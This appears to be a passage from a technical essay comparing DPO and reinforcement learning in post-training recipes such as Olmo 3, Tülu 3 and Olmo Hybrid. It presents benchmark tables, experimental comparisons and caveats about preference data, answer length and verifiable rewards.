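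Choosing the larger model's solution over the smaller model's is a rough way to label pairs, but it can be right far more often than wrong. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the larger Qwen model scored 71.0% and the smaller one 15.2%. If their successes were independent, only the chosen solution would be correct in about 60% of pairs on such problems, and only the rejected solution in about 4%.

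The developers compared DPO on these pairs with further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone. Both runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter development model. The table gives scores as percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen traces | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 64.5 |
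| DPO on the pairs | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the stronger model's chosen traces made it worse on all ten tests, while DPO on the same traces improved its mathematics and programming. The developers suspect that the model had already trained on better traces and had nothing more to gain by copying these. The experiment does not compare DPO with reinforcement learning.

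The result seems to conflict with the evidence that DPO works best on a model's own answers, since Olmo generated none of these traces. One possible explanation is that Qwen3's traces were fairly similar to what Olmo would generate, because Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the makers of Qwen3.

The choice of pairs also made a large difference for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a reasoning trace. With the older OLMo 2 preference data, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter development model from 65.5% to 71.3% on MATH but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 17.9% to 12.7%. Pairs made by delta learning raised the scores to 79.1% and 22.0%. The developers had first tried to improve the older data by having stronger models write and judge the answers, but this brought no overall gain. They suspect that both answers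 in a pair had become too good to contrast usefully. Results improved when they added weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a DPO stage

*Olmo 3* also tested whether DPO is a useful step before reinforcement learning. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on each of two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, one after supervised fine-tuning alone and the other after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

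| Stages completed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| All three | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

The model that went through all three stages had the highest average score. DPO without reinforcement learning had a higher average than reinforcement learning without DPO, and led by more than 4 points on both AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Adding reinforcement learning after DPO lowered both scores slightly. Its clearest benefit was on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

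These figures come from single training runs, so differences between runs could matter. Noise in the tests is unlikely to explain gaps of 4 points, because *Olmo 3* reports that repeated evaluations typically vary by about 0.5 points for AIME 2024 and 0.3 for LiveCodeBench.

DPO also had the advantage of training on pairs from a Qwen model that scored 89.6% on LiveCodeBench, while reinforcement learning had only the policy's own attempts and their rewards. The comparison shows that this DPO stage was useful, but a team without access to a stronger model might not get the same benefit.

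DPO may help the reinforcement learning stage that follows by increasing the number of problems the policy can sometimes solve, which provides more correct solutions to reinforce. After DPO, the Olmo model gave less varied answers but was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

Starting from DPO mattered less on some tests. On OMEGA, a mathematics test whose problem types also appeared in the reinforcement learning data, both starting points led to similar scores. Lambert and colleagues had found something similar on GSM8K with Tülu 3, where runs from the fine-tuned model and from the DPO model reached the same reward on the training problems. However, the runs from the fine-tuned model moved further from their starting point, and runs from the stronger starting model usually did better on the test problems.

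Reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without a DPO stage. In their RL-Zero experiments, the Olmo developers followed the R1-Zero approach and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. Its AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps, then more slowly. When the developers gave random rewards as a control, none of the benchmark scores improved, which makes it unlikely that the gains came from recalling test problems seen in pretraining.

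### Gains at each stage of Olmo 3

The next table gives the results for the finished Olmo 3 models. Olmo 3.1 Think has the same fine-tuning and DPO stages as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think but a longer reinforcement learning run, 2,300 steps instead of 750.

| Model | Test | After fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | +5.1 | +1.9 |
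| Olmo 3 Think 7B | LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | +4.5 | +7.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | +13.2 | +12.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | −1.2 | +10.7 |
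| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | +15.1 | +34.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | +14.2 | +5.1 |

The size of reinforcement learning's gains relative to DPO's depends heavily on how long reinforcement learning runs. On AIME 2025, it had added less than half as much as DPO after 750 steps, but more than DPO after 2,300. The developers stopped there because they had run out of computing resources, although performance was still rising. The extra steps did not improve results on LiveCodeBench.

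For the Instruct models, answer length makes the gains harder to interpret. These models give short answers after supervised fine-tuning, and longer answers tend to improve mathematics scores. The chosen answer in a preference pair is also often the longer one. In a fifth of the pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, the chosen answer was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one.

The developers limited this length difference to 100 tokens in pairs about everyday conversation. They accepted lower AIME and MATH scores after DPO because they preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. Reinforcement learning starting from this model was steadier and produced a better final model than reinforcement learning starting from a higher-scoring DPO model trained without the limit. Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning may therefore be a recovery of points that the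 developers chose to give up during DPO.

DPO produced most of the improvement in general chat. On AlpacaEval, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 12.4% to 33.5%, and reinforcement learning added only one more point. DPO also raised Olmo 3 Think 32B from 69.1% to 78.6%, but the score fell back to 69.1% after the longer reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning helped more with following exact instructions. On IFEval, DPO lowered the score of Olmo 3 Think 7B by 2.0 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by 12.3.

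Both DPO and reinforcement learning improved these models' mathematics, so the two stages do not divide neatly into style and reasoning. DPO did more to satisfy general preferences, while reinforcement learning did more to improve how well the models followed instructions that a program could check.

### Other recipes from 2025 and 2026

Lambert reports that the SmolLM 3 developers independently chose the same pair of Qwen models for their preference data. Lambert also surveys other recent recipes, including those for Liquid AI's LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. LFM2 used a length-normalised form of DPO on semi-online data, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nemotron 3 had an offline stage that combined DPO with a loss that classifies each answer separately. A reward model that writes out its judgements scored the data for this stage.

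Some models still finish training with DPO. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary Instruct model with a new architecture, trained first on reasoning traces, then on ordinary instructions and finally with DPO on the Olmo 3 preference pairs. Its developers used only part of the Olmo 3 recipe for this early test, so the fact that they skipped reinforcement learning does not mean they found it unhelpful.

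Lambert thinks DPO leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works especially well in recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many other models, and may add less in simpler ones. He argues that most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models. Outsiders cannot check how much the makers of the strongest closed models use DPO, because these companies publish little about their training.

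The public evidence is also less varied than one might expect from the number of models, because Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid all come from the same institute and each recipe builds on earlier ones. The institute reports more failed experiments than most developers, including its attempt to improve the older preference data. Other teams may have tried and dropped a DPO or reinforcement learning stage without reporting it.

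### Checkable answers and learned rewards

The success of reinforcement learning in these recipes is not direct evidence for RLHF with a learned reward model. In the final stage of Tülu 3, a program checked every answer. Programs also checked the answers to about 80% of the prompts in the Olmo 3 Think reinforcement learning data, those on mathematics, code and exact instructions. The remaining prompts were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Qwen3 was a general-purpose judge with no extra training on human preferences for the task.

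In a more direct test for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues added a learned reward model's scores to the correctness reward on GSM8K. The correctness reward alone gave better GSM8K results, and the combined reward gave noisier average scores. A general reward model was still useful as the starting point for PPO's critic, where it gave a higher GSM8K score than the DPO model did.

In the same project, PPO did no better than DPO when trained only on preference data. It became useful as a later stage with a reward based on checkable answers, which suggests that those answers mattered more than the switch from DPO to PPO. However, the comparison on preference data was largely untuned, and Ivison and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for PPO on similar data.

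These recipes also do not show that the final stage needs PPO or GRPO, because that stage also changed the source of feedback. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 labelled their DPO pairs using a judge or the size of the model that wrote each answer, then used correctness checks on new answers in the final stage. Online DPO with such checks matched GRPO in smaller experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. A developer could test this at larger scale by training one copy of the Olmo 3 DPO model with GRPO and another with online DPO, using the same prompts, correctness checks and amount of computation.
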